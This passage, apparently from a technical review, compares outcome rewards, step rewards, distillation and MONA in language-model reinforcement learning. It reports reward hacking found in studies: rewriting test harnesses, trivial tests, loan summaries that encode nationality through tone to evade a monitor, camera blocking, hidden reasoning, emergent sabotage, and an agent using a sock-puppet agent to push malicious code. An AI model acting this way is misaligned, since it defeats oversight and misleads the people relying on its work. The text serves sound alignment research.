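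The judge couldn't listen to audio, although Fine Cut is largely about sound. Its scores probably helped the agent inspect material and use its tools properly, rather than choose better sound.

### Credit for each test passed

In programming, a common intermediate signal is partial credit for each test that a program passes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared this with all-or-nothing credit for Qwen3-4B, in a setting where the model could cheat by rewriting the function that runs the tests. Cheating began slightly later with per-test credit, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. By the end of training, the amount of cheating was almost the same under both rewards, and the model performed slightly better with per-test credit.

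Wong and colleagues used ten random seeds per experiment, so this result is less likely to depend on one lucky run. The result also makes sense because rewriting the test function passes every test at once, which earns full credit under either reward. Partial credit therefore doesn't create or close this loophole. The result might differ for a loophole that passes only some of the tests, such as printing a common answer.

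In *X-Coder* (2026), researchers checked 700 attempts at programming problems by a model trained on the fraction of tests passed. They found 60 that hard-coded sample answers or guessed, and 59 of these failed every hidden test. Without a comparison model trained on all-or-nothing rewards, the figures don't show whether partial credit encouraged the guessing.

Partial credit can also protect training from faulty tests. *X-Coder* reports a labelling error rate of 5.27% per test. If a problem had 20 tests with independent errors, at least one would be wrong 66% of the time, and a correct program would then receive no reward under all-or-nothing scoring. Per-test credit would usually reduce its reward by only a few percentage points.

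### More attempts instead of more rewards

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress, mostly compensate for too few attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs Python code to operate simulated everyday apps. Tests then check the apps' final state. GRPO needs both successes and failures in a group of attempts. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, 34% of groups of 8 have both, compared with 81% of groups of 32.

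Pu and colleagues therefore made 32 attempts at each task, rewarded only complete success and kept the hardest tasks in the training set. After 90 updates, the model completed 79.5% of the standard test tasks, up from 22.8%. They then changed one setting at a time and trained again:

| Setting | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% |
| Credit for each test passed | 77.7% |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% |
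| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% |

With 32 attempts per task, partial credit gave no benefit. Pu and colleagues call its 1.8-point deficit only suggestive, since each setting had one training run. They tested partial credit only with large groups, where they argue it is unnecessary, and not with groups of 8 attempts, where it should help most. The experiment therefore doesn't show that larger groups and partial credit have the same effect.

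The run with groups of 8 also used a quarter as many attempts in total. For a task with a 5% success rate, 32 attempts produce 1.6 successes on average, whether they form one group or four. Much of the 16.4-point loss may therefore come from less data rather than smaller groups. Pu and colleagues say a comparison with equal computation is the most important remaining check.

Their alternative to dense rewards takes a lot of compute. The main run made 259,200 attempts at just 90 tasks and took about 2,690 GPU-hours. It also needed a reliable checker, because a server fault can make a good attempt look like a failure. Similar runs levelled off at around 47% before the researchers stabilised their servers, and comparable methods reached 73% to 74% afterwards. This gap is far larger than the one between all-or-nothing and partial credit. The claim also applies only to tasks that a program can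 check, which excludes much of the judgement involved in Fine Cut.

Zhao and colleagues used groups of only 8 attempts, so larger groups might have helped outcome-only training on Fine Cut. But Fine Cut scores are graded rather than pass-or-fail, so a group can provide a training signal even when none of its attempts is very good.

### Behaviours the model almost never produces

Making more attempts is least practical when success is extremely rare. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied this case with two artificial tasks. In one, a model earned the outcome reward only if it produced a particular film quotation exactly, and in the other only if it correctly answered a single problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

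For the quotation, the dense reward measured how many single-character changes would turn the model's text into the target. For the mathematics problem, a second language model checked the solution for five milestones. Later milestones earned more than earlier ones, and the right answer always earned the most. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model and task | Before training | Outcome reward | Dense reward |
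|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| The same model, first fine-tuned on the answer, mathematics | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

Dense rewards helped most when success was rare but possible. At a success rate of 0.5%, a model needs about 200 attempts on average to find one success, whereas a dense reward can favour one failed attempt over another. When success was already fairly common, the dense reward added little or nothing, and its errors could hold the model back. The target quotation has 68 characters, so a version with one wrong letter scores 0.985 under the dense reward and 0 under the outcome reward. Clay and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on the quotation,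 Qwen3-1.7B produced an exact match less often with the dense reward than with the outcome reward.

The starting rate doesn't fully explain the results in the table. Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% on the quotation and learned it almost perfectly from outcomes alone, while the mathematics model began at 3.9% and reached only 10.2%. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 updates and then improved rapidly, so some of the other outcome-only runs may have stopped too early.

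The mathematics result also depended on an unusually good proxy. Clay and colleagues designed the milestones for one problem whose answer they knew, and they subtracted 0.3 for circular reasoning and 0.5 for a missing final answer. Even so, the dense reward failed with another version of the model, which they had fine-tuned to avoid the right answer, 117. Its average score climbed to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. The scheme gives 0.6 for reaching all five milestones without the right answer, or for answering 118, a near miss. Clay and colleagues interpret this result as partial learning, but the policy may also have learned to collect partial credit, as in the formatting experiments of Shang and colleagues.

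### A less accurate reward can teach faster

An intermediate signal may also help because it separates the model's usual outputs more clearly than the true reward does. Razin and colleagues tested this with reward models that score complete answers. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, to answer general requests, and used a strong reward model instead of human judgement as the true reward. They compared five learned proxies with a sixth proxy that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave the answers similar scores.

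On answers from the starting policy, the five learned proxies ranked 59% to 66% of pairs correctly. Their reward variance, the spread of their scores for one prompt, was 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the perfect ranker. Training with the perfect ranker raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, a proxy worked better than the true reward, whose variance was 0.26.

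The advantage didn't last, because with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High reward variance wasn't enough either. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much.

These results average three runs per reward model, so they are more reliable than most of the single-run comparisons. But the training method left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division would cancel a uniform narrowing of the scores, so the perfect ranker's disadvantage might be smaller under GRPO.

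### A teacher model as the reward

On-policy distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's scores for each token. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, treat these scores as a reward. The advantage of token $y_t$ after the text $h_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid h_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give the token. The signal has no delay, but each token gets credit only for its own score. A phrase that starts an endless repetition therefore incurs no penalty for the text that follows.

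Distillation worked well when the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the teacher was a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. On three years of AIME problems, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. With the other pair, the student was the untuned Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-4B. Accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%, while 99.4% of the student's answers reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

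The training loss fell smoothly in both cases, so it gave no warning of the collapse, but the teacher's scores did. Before training, Cui and colleagues sorted the student's answers into ten groups by the teacher's average score. With the successful pair, answers in the higher-scoring groups were more often correct and usually shorter. With the other pair, the highest-scoring answers were long, repetitive and almost never correct. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common. This is a clear counterexample to the description of teacher scores as "unhackable", because the student learned to produce text that the teacher rated highly but would hardly ever have written.

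Better training data reduced the problem without changing the teacher. When Cui and colleagues excluded answers that reached the length limit from training, the student's average accuracy over four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers remained. Starting with a student already trained on worked solutions gave 16.4%, but that student was also stronger to begin with.

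Successful distillation made the student more reliable but didn't enable it to solve new problems. The original student solved 73 of the AIME problems at least once when the researchers sampled enough answers. It solved 65 of those problems after training with one teacher and 63 after training with another, and no others in either case. This fits a signal that can only score what the student already writes. Cui and colleagues didn't run outcome-only training on the same students, so their experiments show when a teacher's scores fail, but not whether those scores beat outcome rewards.

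Zhao and colleagues did include such a comparison in their video-editing study. Their teacher was a frozen copy of the starting model with extra information that the student couldn't see. When the teacher saw reference answers, the student scored 0.277, about the same as before training. When it saw a suggested action for each turn, the student's score fell to 0.044, and its reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59. A teacher given a suggested action may need little reasoning, so the student may have learned to skip the reasoning even though it didn't have the suggestion. Zhao and colleagues didn't establish the cause. These runs also used one attempt per task instead of eight, which makes the comparison with outcome rewards uneven.

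### What decides the result?

The success of intermediate rewards seems to depend less on the number of turns than on how hard it is to find a better attempt and learn from it. Outcome rewards become noisier as the number of steps grows, so intermediate rewards should help more in long episodes, and Fine Cut supports this. But partial credit didn't help on AppWorld, where attempts averaged 42.5 turns during training, more than the three shorter editing tasks took under outcome-only training. The largest gain from a dense reward came in mathematics, where each attempt was a single solution.

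A low starting success rate explains more. Dense rewards helped Clay and colleagues' models most when success was rare, and Pu and colleagues gained little from partial credit when they made many attempts. The useful quantity is the expected number of successes, which is only 0.16 for 32 attempts at a 0.5% success rate. But this doesn't explain why the two models that began near 4% ended so far apart, or why Rough Cut gained nothing from step scores when its starting score was nearly as low as Fine Cut's (0.205 against 0.152).

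The length of training helps explain why an early gain can become a loss. Razin and colleagues' models learned faster with proxies at first, and the damage from step scores in the video-editing study was clearest after update 30. The worst behaviour in Cui and colleagues' failed distillation also built up gradually, but their successful pair didn't collapse in the same number of updates. More training is dangerous only if the proxy has an error that the policy can exploit.

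Proxy quality is therefore the explanation that fits the results best, provided that quality means how well the proxy separates good from bad among the outputs the policy produces. The mathematics milestones separated them well, and so did the teacher in the successful distillation. The teacher in the failed distillation mostly ranked the student's worse answers above its better ones. In the coding comparison, both rewards gave full credit to the same cheat, so neither was better at preventing it.

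A designer can check this before training by scoring a sample of the policy's outputs and comparing the scores with true results, as Cui and colleagues did. The check would have caught their bad teacher. It might have missed the problem with the video-editing judge, because the untrained agent hit a limit in only 1.5% of attempts and the habit of not finishing developed during training. The designer would therefore need to repeat the check as the policy changes.

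Most of the large effects still need replication. Zhao and colleagues ran each method only once, as did Pu and colleagues, and Clay and colleagues' most striking result concerns one mathematics problem. The coding comparison was the best replicated, with ten seeds, and it found almost no difference.

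## Is it riskier to reward results or to reward steps?

The outcome reward is misspecified in the version of the step-four example where substituting is usually an invalid shortcut. In cases like this, a flawed judgement of the steps can be the safer signal, as long as it isn't too flawed.

In that example, substituting gives the right number in 80% of attempts but produces a valid derivation, which is what the designers want, in only 10%. Expanding does both in 20% of attempts. Suppose a judge accepts every valid derivation and rejects every wrong answer, but misses a fraction $f$ of the invalid shortcuts that reach the right number. Substituting then scores $0.1 + 0.7f$ on average and expanding scores 0.2, so expanding scores higher only if $f$ is below one in seven. If the judge misses one shortcut in five, its error in estimating the designers' gradient is a fifth of the final mark's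 error, but it still trains the model to take the shortcut. Training may also raise $f$, because the shortcuts that remain are the ones the judge misses.

### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argued for rewarding steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Their argument has four premises.

**Some important tasks have no outcome to reward.** A thirty-year forecast can't be scored before the next training update, and policy advice and theoretical research raise similar problems. In the crossover formula, $N$ is close to zero for such tasks, so even a rough judgement of the steps is better than nothing. People already rely on such judgements. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, even though they hadn't seen similar telescopes succeed.

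**Outcome measures can't fully separate what is good from what seems good.** As systems become more capable, they get better at finding whatever raises the measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that some system will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is easier than doing the task. The racing boat that circled for points is a harmless example of the same problem.

**Long tasks can be split into short ones that people can judge.** Stuhlmüller and Byun call splitting tasks this way the fundamental problem for their approach. Their example is a review of the evidence on iron supplements, in which a system clarifies the question, finds studies, checks each one for relevance and bias, and combines those that pass. This premise is the weakest of the four because, although literature reviews have recognised procedures, DeepSeek-AI found it hard even to define a step in general reasoning.

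**Whichever approach becomes established will be hard to replace.** Developers should therefore learn to supervise steps before they need to. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that the pressure to train on outcomes is stronger than the pressure to supervise steps. Training a whole system on one measure almost always improves that measure, and end-to-end training has already displaced structured systems for vision and language. A reader commenting on Ought's post doubts that anyone running a process-based system would resist that pressure. Another comment suggests using scarce human supervision to specify the outcome better. This is a serious alternative where the outcome can be checked, since experts can spend their time on stricter tests as easily as on labelling steps.

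### What an auditor can't judge

Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* examines a stricter version of the idea, which Holden Karnofsky described to him and credited mainly to Paul Christiano. The AI thinks without access to the outside world, then proposes one action, such as sending an email. People audit a small share of these proposals before anyone carries them out. Training applies each audit score only to the thinking since the previous proposal, so it never rewards an action for its real consequences.

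Byrnes accepts that this would solve the intended problem. Without it, an AI might acquire a little money or influence that it shouldn't have, do better at its task as a result, and learn to do it again more boldly. The audits would also train the AI to make its proposals look better than they are, but Byrnes agrees with Karnofsky that this is much less dangerous.

The main objection to rewarding steps is that it could make the AI much less capable. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. To reward this correctly, the auditor has to recognise it as the one useful proposal among perhaps a million similar ones, which could take almost as much knowledge of the project as the AI has. Or the AI might want to buy a laser-safety standard for $225 to settle a doubt. The purchase is worthwhile only if the AI is in doubt, and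 the auditor can't see whether it is. Byrnes thinks the loss of capability could be so great that such a system would achieve nothing significant.

Byrnes also argues that rewarding steps can still bring in outcomes, because an auditor judges a step partly by what they expect to happen next. An AI that is good at predicting audits will therefore form its own expectations about the future, and may develop preferences about it. Training strengthens those preferences as long as they help the AI pass the next audit. In an unfamiliar situation, they could lead the AI to pursue long-term aims that no auditor approved.

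These objections assume that advanced AI will learn mainly by reinforcement learning, with a planner and a critic, and Byrnes warns that they may not apply to language models. This caveat matters most for the objection about lost capability. A language model learns a lot about planning from text before reinforcement learning begins, so audits would not have to teach it everything. The objection that audits bring outcomes back into the reward is harder to dismiss, because any useful auditor has to think about consequences.

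### One step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and tested it. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to choose the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later reward. MONA replaces the later reward with an overseer's forecast, so the policy maximises

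$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. In practice, the algorithm cuts each episode into single steps, adds the forecasts to the rewards and runs an ordinary policy gradient update on each step separately. Nothing that happens later changes an action's score.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is rewarded for the share of tests it passes. The program passes all of the tests if they are trivial and 60% if they are thorough. An overseer checks only that the tests are correct, so it gives both sets 0.1. Ordinary training adds the later reward to this score, giving the trivial tests 1.1 and the thorough ones 0.7, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA leaves the later reward out of the test-writing step, so both sets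 get 0.1. The model then has no incentive to write trivial tests, even if the overseer can't tell that they are trivial, but it doesn't learn to write thorough ones either.

MONA's reward is close to a critic's estimate at λ = 0, with the overseer's forecast in place of the critic's prediction. However, setting λ = 0 does not by itself stop a model from learning to write trivial tests. A learned critic fits observed results, so after enough episodes it would predict a pass rate of 1 after trivial tests and 0.6 after thorough ones. The test-writing step would then be rewarded for trivial tests just as it is under ordinary training. MONA prevents this by keeping the forecast separate from observed outcomes. Training critics on final results, which fixed PPO's failure on long answers, would therefore defeat MONA's purpose.

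The short horizon is just as necessary. If a designer kept the full horizon and used the same forecasts for potential-based shaping, the best policy would not change, so any reward hack it contained would remain.

### Trivial tests, coded loan summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Two were language-model tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent, and within each of these, both methods used the same rewards.

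The first task used 649 programming problems for training. A second language model checked whether the agent's tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted it. Across ten runs per method, MONA scored lower on the training reward but higher on separate, high-quality tests.

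In the loan task, the agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The agent received +1 for a rewarded decision and −1 for any other, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality. Agents trained with MONA averaged about 0.4, and agents trained ordinarily averaged more.

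A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but both agents almost entirely avoided the penalty. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the agent's summary described the same finances more negatively. Changing the nationality label sharply reduced the ordinary agent's reward but hardly affected MONA's. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, and the ordinary agent still used tone instead of naming the nationality, so the monitor doesn't explain why the agent used a hidden code. The model probably already tended not to mention nationality, and learned during training to convey it in other ways.

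The third environment is a four-by-four grid in which the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both in and collect two rewards. With a horizon of one step, the agent didn't learn to block the camera. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often. When MONA started from a policy that always blocked the camera, it learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it needed from scratch.

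These environments show that the incentive works as the theory predicts, but they are small. Both language tasks have only two steps, and in the grid the researchers computed the forecasts from a policy that already behaved perfectly. A fourth environment, a two-agent auction, was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

### When the overseer looks at outcomes

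Farquhar and colleagues also tested a forecast based on results. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of a model, let it make the decision and used the resulting reward as the approval. Reward hacking came back, even though the agent was still optimising only one step. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to favour Welsh applicants.

The rollout labels used for many process reward models have the same weakness, because they can reward a step for setting up an exploit later in the answer. Calling a signal "process supervision" doesn't tell a designer whether it keeps outcomes out. Farquhar and colleagues rank six kinds of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

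1. The overseer predicts how the action would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
3. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer scores the result.
6. The overseer waits for the real result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

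The third kind can fail without any simulation. Traders who noticed the code in a loan summary would predict a high reward, and their prices would pass that reward back to the agent. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second kind to be best in many cases, but they leave testing the full range to others.

### The price of short-sightedness

MONA should get less of the measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, and this is a loss when that reward is sound. Farquhar and colleagues use the same example as Byrnes, move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Expert Go players at first thought the move was a blunder, so a human overseer would have predicted a poor result from it, and MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

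However, the loss doesn't have to reduce the agent to imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert from every state if the forecast after each action equals the expert's true expected future reward, because the agent can pick the best available action at every step instead of copying the expert's choice. But real overseers can't guarantee accurate forecasts, and accuracy is harder to achieve when they can't check their forecasts against results.

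MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still have written a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which may be hard with a very capable agent.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is the start of a replication. Heath re-ran the simplest version of the grid experiment and took the results for the neural-network version from data the original team had released. Heath then tried replacing the exact forecasts with learned ones.

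| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely manages the task has little chance to cheat at it. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. The learned forecast also subtracted one classifier's estimate of hacking from another's estimate of intended behaviour. Training the hacking classifier requires someone who can recognise the hack, and MONA is attractive mainly because it avoids that requirement.

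### When step rewards teach concealment

The case against rewarding steps is that it can train reasoning that only looks right. The loan task provides direct evidence, because the agent's summaries satisfied the monitor while passing on the information it was meant to block. Baker and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising signs of cheating in a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

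A designer who trains against a monitor also loses it as a source of evidence. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance, because training against a weak monitor selects for misbehaviour it can't detect. For example, an agent that earns money by sending malicious code might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it.

In these cases, though, a misspecified outcome reward still encouraged the misbehaviour, and any penalty on visible steps added a reason to hide it. MONA used the same loan monitor without producing the code, because the summary received no reward from the later decision. The riskiest arrangement is therefore to add step scores to an exploitable outcome reward and let the outcome affect the reward for every step. This is also the usual arrangement when developers combine process and outcome rewards.

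Rewarding only steps has a narrower risk than rewarding results. The policy can still learn to flatter its overseer, but it gets no reward from a plan whose benefits come only later. How much safer this is depends on how much harm one approved step can do.

### Cheating that spreads

An exploitable reward can cause harm beyond the cheating it directly reinforces. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own training runs that were open to such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people, cooperate with malicious requests and sabotage safety research, although training had not rewarded any of this. Safety training based on ordinary conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversation,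 but problems remained in agent tasks.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented much of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. The harm seems to depend on both the cheating and what the model learns about itself from it. The researchers had made it easy for the model to discover how to cheat, so the study shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often it happens by accident.

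Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a similar pattern across several kinds of training. A model that learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task can apply the same strategy elsewhere, and the behaviour can survive later safety training. The loopholes in Anthropic's study were in outcome rewards, but a model that learned to fool a step judge might generalise in the same way.

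### Training for high scores

Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published days later, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

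*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports part of the reasoning behind the warning, which is that training on human ratings rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and then used a second agent to pose as a user and persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. This strategy took several coordinated steps, like the strategies MONA is meant to discourage, but Field's account doesn't show what kind of reward produced it.

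The warning also applies to rewarding steps. People who rate a chatbot's answer usually judge how good it seems before anyone has acted on it, so their rating is a form of approval much like MONA's. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. An overseer who scores one step at a time faces the same problem.

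Farquhar and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that developers had mostly dealt with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and correcting the reward. They advised against using MONA on the systems of that time because the risks were still limited and monitoring was cheaper. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

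## How much weight should a proxy get, and for how long?

MONA relies on an overseer's forecast for everything beyond the current step. Most training methods instead mix a proxy with observed rewards, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give the proxy and when to reduce that weight.

### Regret plus bias

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, split the cost of relying on a proxy into two parts that add up exactly. Their proxy is a heuristic $h(s)$, a guess at the future reward that the best policy would earn from state $s$. It might come from an engineer's knowledge of the task or from old data. The agent trains on an altered problem with a new reward $\tilde r$ and a new discount factor $\tilde\gamma$:

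$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,h(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

At λ = 1 this is the original problem. At λ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward and the heuristic's estimate of all later rewards. For values in between, it looks about $1/(1-\lambda\gamma)$ steps ahead. GAE combines shaping with a steeper discount in the same way, but it keeps updating its critic, while the heuristic here is fixed.

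If $V^*$ is the value of the best policy in the original problem and $V^\pi$ the value of the trained one, then

$$V^* - V^\pi = \text{Regret} + \text{Bias}$$

Regret measures how badly the agent solves the altered problem. It is the sum, over every step of the trained policy's episodes, of how far the chosen action falls short of the best one in the altered problem. More data usually reduce regret, and a shorter horizon makes it easier to reduce. Cheng and colleagues call it the learning variance, although a poor optimiser would also raise it. Bias is the rest of the shortfall, which remains even when the agent solves the altered problem perfectly. Adding the same constant to the heuristic in every state changes neither term.

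The paper illustrates this with a chain of ten states. The agent starts in state 3 and can move left or right. A small reward lies nearby on the left, while the route to the right passes through a penalty before reaching further rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy goes right. If the agent halves the discount factor and uses no heuristic, it takes the small reward on the left.

Cheng and colleagues then tried two heuristics. The first was the value function of that shortsighted policy, and with λ = 0.5 the agent still failed to learn the best policy. The second was the value function of a policy that moves at random, and with it the agent found the best policy even at λ = 0.5. The random policy earns less from the starting state than the shortsighted one, but its values rise and fall along the chain in much the same way as the true ones. A heuristic can therefore come from a bad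 policy, as long as it ranks the important states correctly.

### How large the bias can be

Suppose the heuristic is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's value in every state, apart from a constant. Cheng and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Bias} \;\le\; \frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

This bound is loose, since at λ = 1 it still allows a bias of $\varepsilon$ although the true bias is zero. A more detailed inequality in the same paper uses the heuristic's errors along the paths of the best policy and the trained one. Under the same assumption, it gives a tighter bound of $2\gamma(1-\lambda)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The table gives both bounds as multiples of $\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

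| λ | Steps the agent looks ahead | Published bound | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,550 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 35 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 100 in total. Even under the tighter limit, an agent whose heuristic is wrong by 1 could lose all of its reward at λ = 0, but at most a tenth of the maximum at λ = 0.95.

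### Why low guesses do less harm

In the detailed inequality, underestimates add to the bias only in states that the best policy visits, while overestimates add to it in states that the trained policy visits. Training can lead the policy towards overestimated states.

Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic heuristics. They call a heuristic improvable if it never rates a state higher than the best next action's reward plus the discounted rating of the following state. Any policy's value function is improvable. With an improvable heuristic, the overestimation term can't add to the bias, so the heuristic only has to be accurate along the best policy's path. TD3 similarly takes the lower of two critics' predictions to limit overestimation.

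A pessimistic heuristic can still be bad. The one that failed in the chain was improvable, because it was the value function of a real policy. It failed because it underrated the states on the right, which the best path passes through.

### More data, longer horizons

Because more data reduces regret but not bias, Cheng and colleagues start with a low λ and raise it towards 1 during training. They tested this on five simulated robot tasks with 30 random seeds each. On a reaching task with sparse rewards, the ordinary algorithm did poorly, while the version with heuristics quickly reached the best performance. The heuristic version also learned faster on the four tasks with frequent rewards, although the gain on one was minor and on another it may have settled on a worse policy. Potential-based shaping with the same heuristics did worse than no shaping.

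These results are better evidence for using a heuristic than for raising λ. On the one task where the researchers varied λ separately, the best schedule kept it almost constant at 0.95, and performance dropped when λ went above 0.98. They also tuned the schedule for each task, so their method had two more adjustable settings than the ordinary algorithm.

A short horizon can help even without a heuristic. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang et al. (2015) studied an agent that estimates from data how its environment responds to actions, then plans as if the estimate were exact. They prove that a lower discount factor leaves fewer policies that could be optimal. With ten states and two actions, the number ranges from 1 at $\gamma = 0$ to at least 256 of the 1,024 policies when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With fewer candidates, the agent is less likely to choose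 a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimate, just as restricting a model class reduces overfitting.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $n$ samples of each action in each state, the loss from planning with $\gamma$ when the true discount factor is $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} \;+\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

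where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and the second is the cost of scarce data. In randomly generated environments with a true discount factor of 0.99, the best planning discount was lower than that and rose as the data grew.

This protection suits tasks with frequent rewards, not language models that get their only reward at the end of a long answer.

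### Lowering the proxy weight

The same reasoning suggests how fast the proxy weight $w$ should fall. Suppose the outcome reward and the proxy both estimate the effect of a step. After $N$ episodes the outcome's estimate has variance $\sigma^2/N$, while the proxy has bias $b$ and almost no variance. If the designer adds $w$ times the proxy's estimate to the outcome's and divides by $1+w$, the mean squared error is

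$$\frac{\sigma^2/N + w^2b^2}{(1+w)^2}$$

The error is lowest when the proxy's weight is $w = \sigma^2/(Nb^2)$, which is the crossover number of episodes divided by $N$. In the 100-decision example, the best weight is 11 after 100 episodes, 1 after 1,100 and 0.1 after 11,000.

Designers can't follow this rule exactly in a real run, because they rarely know the bias and it may change during training. But the rule explains why a fixed weight can help early and do harm later. In the video-editing study, step scores beat outcome rewards overall only when the researchers lowered the step scores' weight to zero partway through training.

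Timing matters because a policy may keep what it learned from the proxy. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes models that had learned to exploit a flawed reward. Switching them to the true reward suppressed the exploits, but direct probes still found the capability at almost full strength, and the exploits returned quickly when the researchers restored the flawed reward. When they blocked two of three kinds of exploit, the model concentrated on the third.

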